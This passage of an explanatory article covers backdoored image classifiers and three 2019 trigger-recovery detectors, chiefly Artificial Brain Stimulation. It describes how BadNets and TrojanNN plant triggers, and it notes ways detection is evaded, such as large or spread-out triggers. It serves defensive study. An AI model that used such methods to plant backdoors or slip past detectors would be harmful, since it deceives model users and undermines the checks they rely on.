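# Artificial Brain Stimulation, TABOR and DeepInspect: detecting a backdoored neural network by recovering its trigger

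## Backdoors, triggers and the search that all three detectors build on

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour hidden in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. The best-studied case is the image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture one of a fixed list of labels. A backdoored classifier labels ordinary pictures about as well as any other classifier. But when a picture contains the trigger, the network assigns it the target label, which the attacker chose, whatever else the picture shows. The trigger can be as simple as a small white square in one corner.

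Backdoors are a risk because many people use networks they didn't train. Training a large network takes expensive hardware and a great deal of data, so they pay someone else to do it, or download a finished network and adapt it. They receive a file of numbers called weights, often millions of them, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. In 2019 three research groups published detectors for these users: Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), TABOR and DeepInspect. Each detector inspects a finished model, tries to reconstruct the trigger without having seen a triggered picture, and uses the reconstruction to decide whether the model has a backdoor. All three aimed to improve on an earlier detector called Neural Cleanse.

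### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to tamper with the training data. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who hires a dishonest contractor to train a network. The contractor copies some of the training pictures, stamps the trigger on the copies, relabels them with the target label and trains the network on the mixture. This teaches a single set of weights both to do the real task and to overrule the normal answer when the trigger appears. Ideally the contractor would use a separate network to handle the trigger, but the user has already fixed the network's structure.

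Gu and colleagues showed that one bright pixel in the bottom right corner was enough to trigger a backdoor on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network for each of the 90 ways of passing one digit off as another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the networks failed to give stamped digits the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. They also tested American traffic signs, using triggers the size of a Post-it note. The network classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. With a yellow square as the trigger, average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. A real Post-it on a stop sign near their office also worked. The backdoor weakened but survived when they retrained the network to read Swedish signs, with accuracy of 74.9% on clean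 pictures and 61.6% on pictures with the trigger.

BadNets requires control over the training. In 2018, Liu, Ma and colleagues removed that requirement in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. Their attack, now usually called TrojanNN, starts from a trained model and doesn't need the original data. The attacker first fixes the shape and position of the trigger, such as an apple logo, then picks the neuron (one of the network's internal units) with the strongest total connections to the layer before it. Finally, the attacker uses gradient descent to adjust the logo's pixels in small steps that raise the neuron's activation, the number it passes on, as high as possible. In a face-recognition network, this raised one neuron's activation from 0 to 107.

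The attacker still needs training pictures, and generates substitutes from the network. For every label, the same kind of search alters a starting image until the network assigns it to that label with high confidence. The attacker then retrains only the layers between the chosen neuron and the output, using each synthetic picture twice, once unaltered with its own label and once with the trigger added and the target label. Liu and colleagues tested the attack on models for faces, speech, age and sentence sentiment. The models lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the trigger worked on 90.8% to 100% of the original test inputs.

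Attackers can still use both routes. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describe poisoned data as the most common way to plant a backdoor. They also list direct changes to the weights and malicious changes to the network's architecture.

A careful buyer will test a new network on held-out pictures with known labels and accept it if it labels enough of them correctly. This test misses the backdoor because none of the pictures carries the trigger. Trying random triggers is hopeless too, because a patch of 4×4 colour pixels can take 256^48 forms, even before counting its possible positions. An attacker can also raise the network's test score by including the evaluation data in the retraining. When Liu and colleagues did this, their backdoored face recogniser scored 1.6 points higher than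 the original, though the trigger then worked on only 67% of the original pictures.

### Spotting an input, judging a model, recovering a trigger

Research on defences mixes three tasks that need different tools. One is spotting triggered inputs, which means checking each picture as it reaches a working system. STRIP, for example, distorts the incoming picture heavily and checks whether the predicted class changes. An ordinary picture tends to change class, while a triggered one tends to stay in the target class. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) point out in *ABS* that such checks assume the defender already knows the model is backdoored.

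Judging a model happens earlier, before deployment, and produces a yes-or-no answer on whether it has a backdoor. This does not strictly require recovering the trigger, since some of the detectors that Reese and colleagues describe look only for statistical anomalies in the weights.

Trigger recovery, also called trigger inversion, reconstructs the trigger pattern from the model by optimisation. This takes more work than only deciding whether the model has a backdoor, but the result is more useful. The defender can inspect the recovered pattern, stamp it on new pictures and count how many change class. The search also identifies the target label, which shows what the attacker wanted the system to do. The defender can then use the pattern to retrain the network to ignore it.

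### The search in Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), split every candidate trigger into two parts. The mask M determines which pixels the trigger replaces, and the pattern Δ determines the colours it puts there. Stamping the trigger on a picture x gives

x(1 − M) + ΔM

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where M is 0 the original pixel stays, and where M is 1 the pattern takes over completely. Values in between blend the two, and they are there for a practical reason: gradient descent can only adjust a mask that changes smoothly.

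For a given label y, Neural Cleanse then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x(1 − M) + ΔM)) + λ·|M|

over a set of clean pictures x. Here f is the network, whose weights stay fixed throughout. The first term, ℓ, is the classification loss, which is high as long as the network gives stamped pictures a low probability of being y. The second term is a regulariser, a penalty that makes the search prefer some triggers over others. |M| is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of all its values, so that a solid 4×4 patch counts 16. The weight λ sets how much a larger mask costs relative to a missed classification. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the trigger keeps flipping more than 99% of the clean pictures. They run the whole search once for every label, treating each in turn as if it were the target.

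The true target label should stand out because the search can reach it with a smaller mask than the other labels need. Suppose an attacker has planted a 4×4 patch that turns any traffic sign into a speed-limit sign. A successful search for the speed-limit label then need not return a mask larger than 16 pixels. The attacker has planted no such patch for the yield label, so a patch that turns every picture into a yield sign has to override whatever the pictures show, which normally takes many more pixels. The small solution for the target label follows from what a backdoor is, but the claim about the other labels is an empirical assumption, and much of the later trouble with the method comes from models where it fails.

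Detection has to rely on a trigger's size rather than its success rate because, given enough pixels, the search finds a working trigger for almost any label. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) gives recent figures for CLIP, a model that links pictures with text. The triggers that Neural Cleanse recovered there succeeded more than 99% of the time in both clean and backdoored models, and the target label's success rate differed from the rest by less than one percentage point. Mask sizes ranged from 575 to 4,896 for the target labels of four backdoored models, compared with 9,875 in the clean model.

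### Deciding when a mask is too small

The search gives the defender one mask size per label. To decide whether the smallest is suspicious, Wang and colleagues use a test based on the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by this scaled MAD. A label with an index above 2 is an outlier, but only outliers with small masks are treated as suspicious.

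For example, a model with ten labels might have recovered mask sizes of 12, 60, 62, 65, 66, 70, 80, 95, 110 and 140. The median is 68. The distances from it are 2, 2, 3, 6, 8, 12, 27, 42, 56 and 72, with a median of 10, so the scaled MAD is 14.8. The smallest mask is 56 below the median, which gives an index of 56 / 14.8 = 3.8. The test therefore flags that mask's label as the target and reports the model as backdoored. The mask of 140 has an even higher index, 4.9, but a label that is unusually hard to reach does not suggest a backdoor.

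Using the median matters because extreme values inflate the standard deviation. The ten sizes have a mean of 76 and a standard deviation of about 34, so an ordinary outlier test based on those two figures would give the smallest mask a score of 1.9 and miss it. Detection also depends heavily on the mask sizes of the labels without a backdoor. With the other nine sizes unchanged, the median-based test would still catch a mask of 38 but not one of 39.

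### The first results

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They planted four of the backdoors themselves with the BadNets method, using a white square that covered roughly 1% of the picture as the trigger. These four models classified handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and faces from two datasets (YouTube Face and PubFig). The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, were face recognisers that the TrojanNN researchers had shared, with triggers covering 7% of the picture. All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones stayed below 2. The method gave the same verdicts when the search used half of the test pictures instead of the training set.

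| Model | Labels | Planted mask size | Recovered mask size | Other labels wrongly flagged | Planted trigger's success before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0 | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0 | 97.4% | 0.1% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 23 | 97.2% | 6.7% |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0 | 97.0% | 6.1% |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 1 | 99.9% | 3.7% |
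| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0 | 97.6% | 0.0% |

The method succeeded on every model tested, but there were only six, and each had a fixed patch of the kind the method assumes. In the YouTube Face model, it also flagged 23 labels that no attacker had chosen. These are not strictly false alarms, since the model did contain a backdoor, but an analyst would still end up investigating them.

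In the four BadNets models, the recovered trigger sat in the right corner and roughly resembled the planted square. In the two TrojanNN models, it appeared elsewhere in the picture, looked different, and was smaller than the original, by a factor of about eleven in one model and six in the other. Wang and colleagues also compared the 1% of neurons that mattered most to the original trigger with the 1% that mattered most to the recovered one. The overlap between the two sets, as a share of all the neurons in either, ranged from 0.58 to 0.89 in the BadNets models but was only 0.10 and 0.12 in the TrojanNN models. They attribute this to the TrojanNN attack, which disturbs many neurons besides the chosen ones, so that many different patterns can activate the backdoor and the search returns the smallest. The search can therefore correctly identify a backdoored model even when the trigger it recovers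 is one the attacker never used.

For the repair, they took a tenth of the training pictures (all of them for PubFig, which has few), stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of that sample, kept the correct labels and retrained the network for a single pass. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Retraining without the trigger left the BadNets backdoors more than 93% effective, so the recovered trigger was responsible for repairing those models. In the TrojanNN models, retraining on clean pictures alone cut the backdoor's success rate to 10.9% and 0%, and adding the poorly reconstructed trigger helped little. Reese and colleagues describe the complete removal of a backdoor as a problem that is still unsolved.

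### What Neural Cleanse left unsolved

Neural Cleanse was known from the start to miss large triggers. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square in the traffic-sign model, the method stopped detecting the backdoor once the square exceeded 14×14 pixels, about 19% of the picture. The limit was 18% on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face. Liu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse for the ABS paper on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It detected every trigger up to 4% of the picture and none above 6%. The limit varies because a trigger can escape detection when its mask is similar in size to those of the other labels, and those sizes differ from task to task. An attacker can also achieve this without a conspicuous patch. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a faint pattern spread over the entire picture, and Neural Cleanse gave the two backdoored models an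 index of 0.96 and 1.12, far below the cut-off. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that combinations of several triggers also cause problems.

The search also needs clean images, and people who publish models often supply very few. In tests by Liu and colleagues with triggers covering 6% of the image, Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of the backdoors when it could use all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but only 20% with one image per label. In *DeepInspect*, Chen, Fu and colleagues argue that training data often contain personal information and are seldom released with the model. They add that Neural Cleanse needs access to the network's internals, which a company selling a model as an online service will not grant.

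Running one search per label is also slow. Searching the YouTube Face model took 14.6 seconds for each of its 1,283 labels, or 5.2 hours in all, and Wang and colleagues estimated that a full analysis of the largest models could take up to 17 days. To save time, they stopped every search early, then finished only those for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones for comparison. This cut the time to 1.3 hours. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid the repeated searches altogether by using a single generator that proposes triggers for all labels.

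A more basic difficulty is that clean models have triggers as well. A natural trigger is a pattern that flips a model's answers although nobody planted it. The network learned it from regularities in clean data. Liu and colleagues saw this when they ran Neural Cleanse on the "deer" label of a CIFAR-10 model and got a shape that probably represented antlers. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, later searched 56 ordinary models from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one clean network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.82% of 50,000 test photographs to a single class. A test based on mask size cannot distinguish such a patch from a planted one.

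Researchers disagree about whether a detector should report natural triggers. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) deliberately excludes them, arguing that they work less reliably in the real world and that conventional defensive training largely removes them. Tao and colleagues reply in effect that an attacker can exploit a natural backdoor just as well as a planted one, and that making a model robust in the usual sense does little against it. Their position is stronger for a user who only wants a safe model, but a user who wants to know whether a supplier has cheated needs to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones.

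Finally, the search may miss the planted trigger even when it examines the right label. The objective has many local minima, solutions that no small change improves, and gradient descent settles in one of them. Guo and colleagues conclude that the search always returns something, whether or not the model has a backdoor, and they designed extra penalties to steer it away from implausible results. Liu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on a model whose trigger was a yellow rectangle and whose target label was "airplane". Depending on the random starting point, it came close to the rectangle 60% of the time and otherwise produced something that looked like a wing. They took this as evidence that a search over pixels needs information from inside the network, which ABS gets from individual neurons.

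## Artificial Brain Stimulation: testing neurons one at a time

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) looks for a backdoor by changing the activations of single neurons and recording how the network's output responds. It is named after electrical brain stimulation, a technique from the nineteenth century in which researchers pass a current through part of a living brain and observe the response. Liu and colleagues overwrite one neuron's activation, leave its neighbours unchanged and check whether the output for some label rises sharply. They search for a trigger only when a neuron looks suspicious, so their search can target a particular neuron, whereas Neural Cleanse's cannot.

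ABS is meant to work with one clean picture per label and to find triggers of any size. An attacker has little reason to keep a trigger small, because nobody sees it until the attack begins. ABS is also meant to detect simple photo filters used as triggers. Instagram's Nashville filter, for example, makes a picture yellowish and raises its contrast. It changes every pixel by an amount that depends on the picture, so no fixed mask and pattern can describe it.

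### One trigger for every picture, one neuron to reveal it

ABS rests on two assumptions, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may fail if either is false. The first is that the trigger will very probably send a picture of any class to the target label, and that each target label has only one trigger. The second is that raising a single neuron's activation is enough to raise the target label's output.

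Liu and colleagues base the second assumption on the poisoned training data. A stamped picture differs from its unaltered copy only in the trigger, so training makes the trigger a strong feature of the target label. They expect one neuron, or a small set, to represent that feature, and they call these neurons compromised. This is plausible, but gradient descent doesn't force a network to store a feature in so few neurons.

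ABS needs so few pictures because Liu and colleagues assume that the trigger works on every picture. They illustrate this with a toy network that has two labels, airplane and car, and two neurons, α and β, in one of its layers. The clean version outputs "car" only when α and β both fall within a limited region. If the "car" output is plotted as height over α and β, this region is a hill. The backdoored version also has a sharp ridge where α is near 70, because there the network outputs "car" whatever the value of β. An ordinary picture of an airplane gives α = 20 and β = 0. Increasing α from there must cross the ridge at 70, and the same happens from any other starting picture because the ridge runs across the whole surface.

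### Stimulating a neuron

For each clean picture, ABS first runs the network and records all the activations. It then replaces the activation of one neuron, say α, with a variable x and keeps the other neurons in that layer at their recorded values, so only the layers after α need to run again. The output for label i is then a function of x alone, Z_i(x), which Liu and colleagues call the neuron stimulation function. In the toy network, α's curve for "car" is 0.1 at x = 20 and peaks at 1.2 near x = 70, while the curves for β have no such peak.

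These curves consist of straight segments because of how the neurons compute. Most image classifiers use a rule called ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. With everything except x held fixed, a neuron γ in the next layer computes

γ(x) = max(0, w·x + c)

where w is the weight of the connection from α to γ, and c collects the fixed contributions from all the other neurons. The graph is flat on one side of x = −c/w and a sloping line on the other. The following layer adds up several such graphs, each multiplied by a weight. The sum can bend only where one of its parts bends, and ReLU then adds a new bend wherever the sum crosses zero. Every later layer repeats this, so the final curve is a chain of line segments.

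Three neurons are enough to make a peak. Suppose one layer contains γ = max(0, x − 60) and θ = max(0, 2x − 140), and the next contains κ = max(0, γ − θ). When x is below 60, all three are zero. Between 60 and 70, only γ feeds into κ, which climbs from 0 to 10. Past 70, θ grows twice as fast as γ, so κ falls, reaching zero at 80. The first of these layers creates the bends at 60 and 70, and the second adds the one at 80.

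In principle, a program could compute the whole curve exactly by finding every bend, layer by layer, but there may be too many bends for this to be practical. If each layer has N neurons, the first layer can cut the line into about N pieces. Each neuron in the second layer can add a bend inside every piece, which makes about N² pieces, and after k layers there can be about N^k. Five layers of 100 neurons could therefore produce about ten billion pieces.

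Real networks probably have far fewer pieces than this figure. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that in a randomly initialised network the average number of linear pieces along a line grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. The count stayed close to that level while they trained small networks on MNIST. Some special networks have exponentially many pieces, but adding a little random noise to the weights removes most of those pieces. Liu and colleagues also found far fewer bends than the worst case allows. Even so, their exact program took hours on a complex network such as ResNet, which is too long for a practical scanner.

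Artificial Brain Stimulation therefore samples the curve, starting at the recorded activation and trying values in both directions. The lower limit is zero, because ReLU never produces a negative activation. There is no fixed upper limit, but every label's curve continues as a straight line past the last bend. Once the slopes have stayed constant for several samples, the program takes exponentially larger steps to confirm that they remain constant, then stops.

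A narrow peak could fall between two samples. To reduce that risk, the program adds more samples wherever three neighbouring ones on any label's curve do not lie roughly on a line. It also staggers the sampling points from label to label, so that a bend in one label's curve leads it to sample the others more densely there too. Liu and colleagues give no bound on how often this heuristic misses a peak.

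### Ranking the neurons

Plenty of neurons in a clean network can raise a label's output. A neuron that responds to wheels, for instance, should favour "car". ABS needs a ranking that puts compromised neurons above these ordinary ones, and it builds the ranking from a quantity called the lift. For a given neuron, label and picture, the lift is the height of the label's peak minus the label's output on the unaltered picture. ABS computes

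lift(n, i) = the smallest lift of label i by neuron n over all pictures that do not belong to class i

score(n) = the largest lift(n, i) minus the second largest

and keeps the ten neurons with the highest scores.

Three hypothetical neurons illustrate the formula. Neuron A lifts "car" by 0.9 to 1.1 on every picture, and its smallest lift across the pictures is at most 0.1 for any other label, so it scores 0.8. Neuron B lifts "car" by 2.0 on most pictures but by only 0.2 on one, so its score cannot exceed 0.2. Neuron C's smallest lifts are 1.5 for "car" and 1.4 for "truck", so it scores 0.1. A ranks first even though B and C produce higher peaks.

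Liu and colleagues take the minimum across pictures because they assume the trigger works on every picture. If stimulating a neuron has little effect on even one picture, the neuron ranks lower, so the method is likely to miss a trigger designed for a single class of pictures. Using the gap between the best and second-best labels filters out neurons that represent a feature shared by several classes. Liu and colleagues show an ordinary neuron of this kind from a CIFAR-10 classifier. Stimulating it raised two labels by similar amounts.

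### Turning a neuron into a trigger

A high rank does not prove that a neuron is compromised. ABS sets the activation directly, and perhaps no picture can produce it. In a backdoored MNIST model, Liu and colleagues found an ordinary neuron and a compromised one with similar curves. They then ran all their pictures, including those with the trigger, through the network. The ordinary neuron's activation never exceeded 1.8, which was too low to raise the label's output at all, while a picture with the trigger drove the compromised neuron's activation to 10.4.

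Artificial Brain Stimulation attributes this to overlap in what ordinary neurons respond to. Changing a picture to raise one neuron's activation also changes others, so the label's output no longer follows the predicted curve. The paper calls this confounding. It should affect a compromised neuron less, because the attacker trained that neuron to react to the trigger whatever else the picture shows.

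ABS tests this by searching for an actual trigger. As in Neural Cleanse, a mask M and a pattern determine the stamped picture x′. For each of the ten neurons, gradient descent minimises

cost = w₁·f₂ − w₂·f₁ + w₃·|M| − w₄·SSIM(x, x′)

where f₁ is the candidate neuron's activation on the stamped picture, f₂ is the change in the activations of the other neurons in its layer, and |M| is the size of the mask. SSIM is a standard measure of how similar two pictures look, and it runs from −1 to 1. Minimising the cost raises the candidate, keeps its neighbours still and shrinks the mask. The term with w₃ matters for patches and the one with w₄ for filters. If the mask grows beyond a cap set by the user, the cost gains a further penalty, a large weight times the mask's size.

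In the toy network, ABS searches for a patch that moves α from 20 to 70 and leaves β at 0. Adding this patch to the airplane raises the "car" output from 0.1 to 1.2, and the network classifies the airplane as a car. The patch has the same effect on other pictures, so ABS reports a backdoor.

Unlike the objective in Neural Cleanse, this cost function has no term for the target label. It only guides the search towards a trigger that excites a given neuron, so it cannot correct the ranking if the wrong ten neurons were picked. A later version that Liu prepared for a competition adds a term for the target label's output. The cost function also rewards the highest activation the search can reach, rather than a particular value such as 70, even though a curve may fall again beyond its peak. The printed formula for f₂ subtracts the old activations from the new ones without taking absolute values,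 so, read literally, it rewards a trigger that lowers the neighbours' activations, although the stated aim is to leave them unchanged.

The choice of weights seems to matter little for patches. On one type of CIFAR-10 network, Liu and colleagues varied w₂ and w₃ by factors of a thousand or more, and the average success rate of the recovered triggers stayed at 98%. But raising w₄, the weight on similarity, from its default of 10 to 100 cut the success rate of recovered filters from 98% to 25%.

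For filters, ABS replaces the stamp with a transformation of the whole picture. It stacks the original picture with three processed copies, which hold the maximum, minimum and average values in a small window around each pixel. Many photo filters depend on such local statistics. ABS then multiplies the stack by a set of weights. These weights are the trigger, and the search adjusts them. Without the similarity term, the search might distort the picture beyond recognition. The method covers only filters that a single transformation of this kind can imitate. Liu and colleagues tested the Nashville filter and the Gotham filter, which turns a picture black and white with a bluish tint. They left more complex transformations to future work.

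### Scoring the recovered trigger

ABS uses 30% of the clean pictures to recover a trigger and tests it on the rest. The attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trigger (REASR) is the share of those remaining pictures that the network assigns to the target label. The model's score is the highest REASR among the ten candidates.

A defender still has to decide from this score whether the model is backdoored. Liu and colleagues propose also computing the REASR for 100 randomly chosen neurons, and reporting a backdoor if a candidate's score is an outlier among them. But they publish raw scores rather than verdicts because, they say, verdicts depend on further settings. Their results therefore show how far apart the scores of backdoored and clean models are, but not how often the method makes errors. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*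 (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022), the code Liu and colleagues released uses a fixed cut-off of 88%.

The scores are also coarse when there are few pictures. One picture per label gives ten pictures for CIFAR-10, so the result on a single picture changes the REASR by ten percentage points or more.

### The test on 321 models

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, far more than the handful in earlier work. They planted 170 of the backdoors themselves, using nine triggers: five patches, two faint perturbations spread over the picture, and the two filters. Most of the pixel-space triggers covered about 6% of the picture. For each patch and filter on CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs (GTSRB), they trained three models, with 1%, 9% and 50% poisoned data. The other seven backdoored models came from the BadNets, TrojanNN and Neural Cleanse teams. In every test,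 they gave ABS one clean picture per label.

The table gives the scores and running times. NiN, VGG, ResNet and LeNet are standard network designs. A dash means the paper reports no value.

| Data and network | Labels | Highest REASR, clean models | REASR, patches and perturbations | REASR, filters | ABS, minutes | Neural Cleanse, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 10 | 80% | 90–100% | 90–100% | 2 | 6 |
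| CIFAR-10, VGG | 10 | 80% | 90–100% | 90–100% | 5 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 10 | 60% | 90–100% | 90–100% | 6 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 10 | 60% | 90–100% | 90–100% | 21 | 23 |
| GTSRB, NiN | 43 | 33% | 97–100% | 98–100% | 4 | 263 |
| GTSRB, VGG | 43 | 65% | 95–100% | 100% | 9 | 503 |
| GTSRB, ResNet110 | 43 | 53% | 93–100% | 98–100% | 26 | 840 |
| GTSRB, LeNet | 43 | – | 100% | – | 4 | 21 |
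| ImageNet photographs, VGG | 1,000 | 20% | 100% | 90–100% | 82 | unfinished |
| Faces, VGG | 2,622 | 10% | 100% | – | 305 | unfinished after 96 hours |
| Age from faces | 8 | 38% | 100% | – | 7 | 7 |
| US traffic signs, object detector | 4 | 5% | 77–98% | – | 21 | – |

Within each row, every backdoored model scored above every clean one, on most tasks by a wide margin. The lowest score for a backdoored model was 77%, from a system that locates signs in street scenes and has a picture of a bomb as its trigger. The clean system for the same task reached only 5%. The recovered patches looked much like the planted ones, though some appeared in a different part of the picture because these backdoors worked wherever the trigger was placed.

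On CIFAR-10, the highest score for a clean model is 80% and the lowest for a backdoored model is 90%, a narrow gap of perhaps one picture. Only two of the twenty clean VGG models reached 80%, and most stayed below 65%. The high-scoring patterns recovered from clean models resembled deer antlers, so these were natural triggers.

No single cut-off separates all the models, since a backdoored sign detector scored 77% and some clean CIFAR-10 classifiers scored 80%. A cut-off of 88% would misclassify the sign detector as clean. Liu and colleagues could compare each model with others trained for the same task, but a user who has downloaded one network usually has no similar models to compare it with. The proposed comparison with 100 random neurons would solve this problem, but the paper gives no results for it.

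The published scores also leave the effect of the poisoning rate unclear. For each patch or filter, the paper gives a single score for the three models with 1%, 9% and 50% poisoned data. It does not specify whether this is the average or the best of the three.

Activation measurements fit the idea of compromised neurons. In the CIFAR-10 NiN models, the recovered triggers raised the activations of compromised neurons by about 102 times their original value, while the increase for candidates that ABS rejected was at most 7.6 times. On average, two to eight of the ten candidates counted as compromised, depending on the dataset and network, and any one of these was enough to recover a working trigger. Using all of them together did not improve the trigger's appearance.

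Liu and colleagues also tried ABS without clean pictures, using the network itself to generate one artificial picture per label. Of the 23 backdoored CIFAR-10 NiN models, 20 still scored at least 80%. Liu and colleagues do not present this as evidence that ABS works without data in general, and a score of 80% would not separate these models from clean ones.

### Where the time goes

ABS was faster than Neural Cleanse in every test that both completed, but its advantage depends on the number of labels. Neural Cleanse runs a full search for every label, whereas ABS runs ten searches regardless of the number of labels. For ResNet110, ABS took 26 minutes and Neural Cleanse took 14 hours with 43 traffic signs, compared with 21 and 23 minutes with the ten CIFAR-10 labels.

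The running time of ABS depends more on the number of neurons, because it has to stimulate every one. In the large face-recognition network, stimulation took five hours and trigger recovery took five minutes. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet110 models, stimulation took less than five minutes and trigger recovery took nearly 17. Liu and colleagues suggest that a fast way to discard uninteresting neurons beforehand would help.

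### Thirty public models

Liu and colleagues tried ABS on 30 face classifiers of unknown origin, downloaded from a public collection, the Caffe model zoo. Fifteen estimated age in eight bands, and fifteen classified gender with two labels. The researchers recovered triggers from one picture per label and tested them on 1,000 other pictures.

Two models scored above 85%, one for age and one for gender. In the age model, the recovered patch made the network assign 88.1% of the test pictures to the 25–32 band, while the next-highest age model scored 57%. The 88.1% model was also slightly less accurate than the rest, at 71.2% against an average of 75.3%, and Liu and colleagues call it "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty". The gender model assigned 85.9% of the stamped pictures to "female", but other gender models scored 83%, 80% and 77%.

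The age model's result deserves attention, but the gender model's is weak evidence because any trigger has an advantage on a two-label classifier. If the score counts pictures of women that the network already classified correctly, a patch with no effect would score around half on a balanced test set, and all fifteen gender models scored at least 55%. The 88% cut-off in the released code would barely flag the age model and would not flag the gender model. Nobody knows whether either model contained a planted backdoor, so the scan can't show how often ABS is right.

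### The comparison with Neural Cleanse

According to the paper's summary, ABS has a detection rate above 90% in most cases. In the paper's comparison with Neural Cleanse on pixel-space triggers, ABS's detection rate is between 95% and 100%. Neural Cleanse's is between 0% and 33% with one picture per label, and mostly between 60% and 78% with the full training set.

These columns measure different things. The Neural Cleanse figure is the share of models in which it flagged the true target label, averaged over five runs. The ABS figure is an average REASR, the share of pictures that the recovered trigger flips. If ten backdoored models each had a REASR of 85%, their "detection rate" would be 85%, even though a cut-off of 80% would catch all ten and a cut-off of 88% would catch none. By the same measure, the highest-scoring clean CIFAR-10 model would have a "detection rate" of 80%.

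The ABS column doesn't quite match the paper's own scores either. The three US traffic-sign models scored 97%, 77% and 98%, an average of 91%, but the comparison gives 100%.

It also leaves out false alarms. Liu and colleagues counted these for Neural Cleanse when they tried to improve its settings. On the CIFAR-10 VGG models, one change raised its detection rate for pixel triggers from 27% to 60%, but the share of clean models it passed fell from 100% to 72%. A fair comparison would count false alarms for ABS too. *FreeEagle* (2023) later did so, allowing about 5% false alarms, and found that ABS detected only 37% to 71% of the models with patch triggers.

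Most triggers in the test were also about the largest that Neural Cleanse can detect on CIFAR-10. ABS is probably the better detector for triggers of this size when few pictures are available, because it gives backdoored models high scores. But the comparison doesn't measure how much better it is.

### Any trigger size, up to the cap

Liu and colleagues describe ABS as "trigger size agnostic", and the review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) lists this as one of its advantages. An experiment in the ABS paper's appendix shows that the claim needs a condition. Liu and colleagues planted triggers covering between 2% and 25% of the picture in CIFAR-10 models and ran ABS with different caps on the mask size. The table gives the REASR for some of the caps.

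| Trigger size | Cap of 2% | Cap of 6% | Cap of 10% | Cap of 14% | Cap of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6% | 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 23% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 14% | 13% | 33% | 60% | 85% | 100% |
| 19% | 15% | 58% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 25% | 40% | 65% | 75% | 100% |

When the cap was at least as large as the trigger, the REASR was at least 85%. With a cap of 6%, it fell to 33% for a trigger covering 14% of the picture, well below the scores of many clean CIFAR-10 models. All the other experiments in the paper used the 6% cap, and most of their triggers covered about 6% of the picture, so the defender's guess about the trigger's size was already right in the main test.

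Setting the cap at 25% every time would let ABS look for larger triggers, but a larger patch can also flip a clean model's predictions more easily, and Liu and colleagues report no scores for clean models at larger caps. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is a real danger, at least on simple pictures. It searched for triggers in MNIST models with patches of up to 10×10 pixels, about 13% of the picture. Patches this large can rewrite the digit, and their success rate in clean models approached 100%. ABS does handle larger triggers than Neural Cleanse if the user raises the cap, but nobody has shown how many more false alarms this causes.

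### Is one neuron enough?

The assumption that one neuron can reveal a backdoor held for all the models Liu and colleagues studied. They also trained models to evade ABS, but ABS still detected these models when it examined more candidate neurons.

Qiu and colleagues later ran the released code on new models and found that it missed backdoors planted with 11% poisoned data, even though the triggers worked on nearly every picture. They suspect that lighter poisoning spreads the backdoor over many neurons. Popovic and colleagues likewise report that the assumption fails for the models of the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes a family of attacks that distribute a backdoor over several layers, partly to defeat detectors that inspect individual neurons.

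Stimulating several neurons at once would take only a small change to the program, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Liu and colleagues left open how to choose which groups to test.

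## TABOR: penalising triggers that look implausible

TABOR (TrojAn Backdoor inspection based on non-convex Optimization and Regularization) reuses Neural Cleanse's trigger search, which runs one label at a time, and adds penalties for triggers that an attacker would be unlikely to plant. To decide whether a network is backdoored, TABOR uses a score that reflects how well the recovered trigger works as well as its mask size, whereas Neural Cleanse uses mask size alone.

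The 2019 preprint and the peer-reviewed 2020 paper describe rather different methods, both called TABOR. The preprint uses four penalties and a five-term score, while the later paper uses one penalty, a pruning step and a two-term score.

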